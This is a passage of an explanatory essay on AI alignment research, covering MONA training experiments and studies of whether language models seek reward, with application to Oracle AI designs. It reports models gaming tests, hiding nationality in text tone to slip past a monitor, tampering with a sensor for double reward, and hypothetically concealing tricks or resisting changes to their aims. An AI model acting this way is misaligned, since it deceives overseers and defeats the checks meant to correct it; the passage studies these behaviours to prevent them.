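In one experiment, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and a second for writing a program that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its measured score rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, despite a lower measured score. The team ran each method ten times.

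In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The data was invented so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text without triggering the monitor. This model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

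The team also used a simple grid world, where an agent could interfere with a sensor to collect the same reward twice. The agent did this more often as its planning horizon grew, and an agent that looked only one step ahead never did it. When the overseer's estimates were less reliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

The results depended heavily on how the overseer judged actions. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval score. The model learned to pass nationality to this copy, and the reward hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. This may prevent a system from learning excellent strategies that the overseer does not understand. They do not recommend MONA for current systems.

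Heath (2026) re-examined the grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original team's published data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version also produced no reward hacking, but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained this version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the result may mostly reflect too little training.

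MONA offers little protection against a single escape message. An Oracle that answers one question per episode already takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a step. It might help more when many answers combine, as when an engineer designs a machine by asking yes/no questions. An overseer could reward each answer for reasons they understand, which would remove the reward for gradually building in a flaw. But if the overseer judged the answers by how well the finished machine worked, training could again reward the Oracle for building in a flaw.

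MONA changes which behaviour earns reward but, like the Oracle designs, cannot ensure that the model adopts the intended aim. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with its own character might pursue a multi-step plan that its training never encouraged.

### Whether language models pursue reward

A trained system may learn a rule that worked during training but that its developers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game-playing agent whose reward was a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Researchers could discover this by moving the coin.

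It is harder to tell whether a language model wants to do the task or to please its grader. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a summary of the same study, explains that both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model different beliefs about the grader's preferences, by training each copy on a different set of invented documents, and compared the copies' behaviour.

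For an early version of one model, the behaviour under test occurred 40 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and 24 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. A version from later in training was much more sensitive to this difference, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average shift towards what the grader supposedly rewarded was 86 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model.

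These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader wants, but they do not show how far ahead the model looks. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people who saw the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model late in training often called it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found its behaviour less worrying for that reason. Their impression from reading its reasoning does not show what the model would do if it could gain from a later episode.

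Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other aims that would usually look the same. For example, a model might care only about the reward for a single action, which might make it less likely to seek power than a model that cares about the whole episode. Or a model might please its grader now to achieve something else later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that this last kind of reward-seeking gives the strongest reason to expect a model to resist later changes to its aims, but lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an open question.

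A model that cares about reward might also respond to promises its developers do not control. Another Redwood Research post describes rival governments or a future hostile AI promising to reward a model retroactively for its help. The post considers it "worryingly likely" that such promises would influence a reward-seeking model, even if all its training rewards came from its developers. This resembles the case of a hostile AI that takes control of an Oracle's grader, but it is a prediction about future models, not an experimental result.

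Training may sometimes discourage such long-range aims. Suppose developers ask a model, in a separate episode after a task, to describe honestly how it earned its reward. A model that cared about later rewards might conceal a trick it wanted to use again, and would then score badly for dishonesty. Training would push it towards honesty in that episode, but it could instead learn to hide its longer-term aim until it had more to lose by being honest.

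*Physics of RL* argues that reward-seeking might not develop at all, even after unlimited reinforcement learning. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap, across a range of recent language models, between the preferences researchers measure in the models and what the models act to obtain. It did not test the latest and most capable models, which may behave differently.

### From language models to Oracles

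These findings apply most directly to an Oracle adapted from a language model. Such a model has already learned from a great deal of text about graders, training and AI systems, and it may carry over existing habits. A network trained from scratch only to forecast a company's profit from its identity, like the one in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, has little opportunity to learn about its grader.

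Most of the evidence also comes from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning on tasks that take many actions, where a model can discover ways to influence its grading. A counterfactual Oracle would learn from the distance between one forecast and one outcome, so it would have fewer chances to discover that it can get a high score without giving a good forecast. The wrong aim would therefore be less likely to earn extra reward in training, but developers would also have fewer chances to notice it.

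Developers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether an Oracle aims for a low recorded loss or for forecasts that match the real outcome. They might train copies of the Oracle on documents containing the false claim that the grader adds 5 to every outcome before comparing it with the forecast. An Oracle that aimed for a low recorded loss would add 5 to its forecasts, while one that aimed to match the real outcome would not. This test would not distinguish an Oracle that treats the outcome as fixed from one that would change it if it could. To test for that difference, the developers would have to offer the Oracle a believable way to change the outcome, and an Oracle that recognised the test could pass by leaving the outcome alone.
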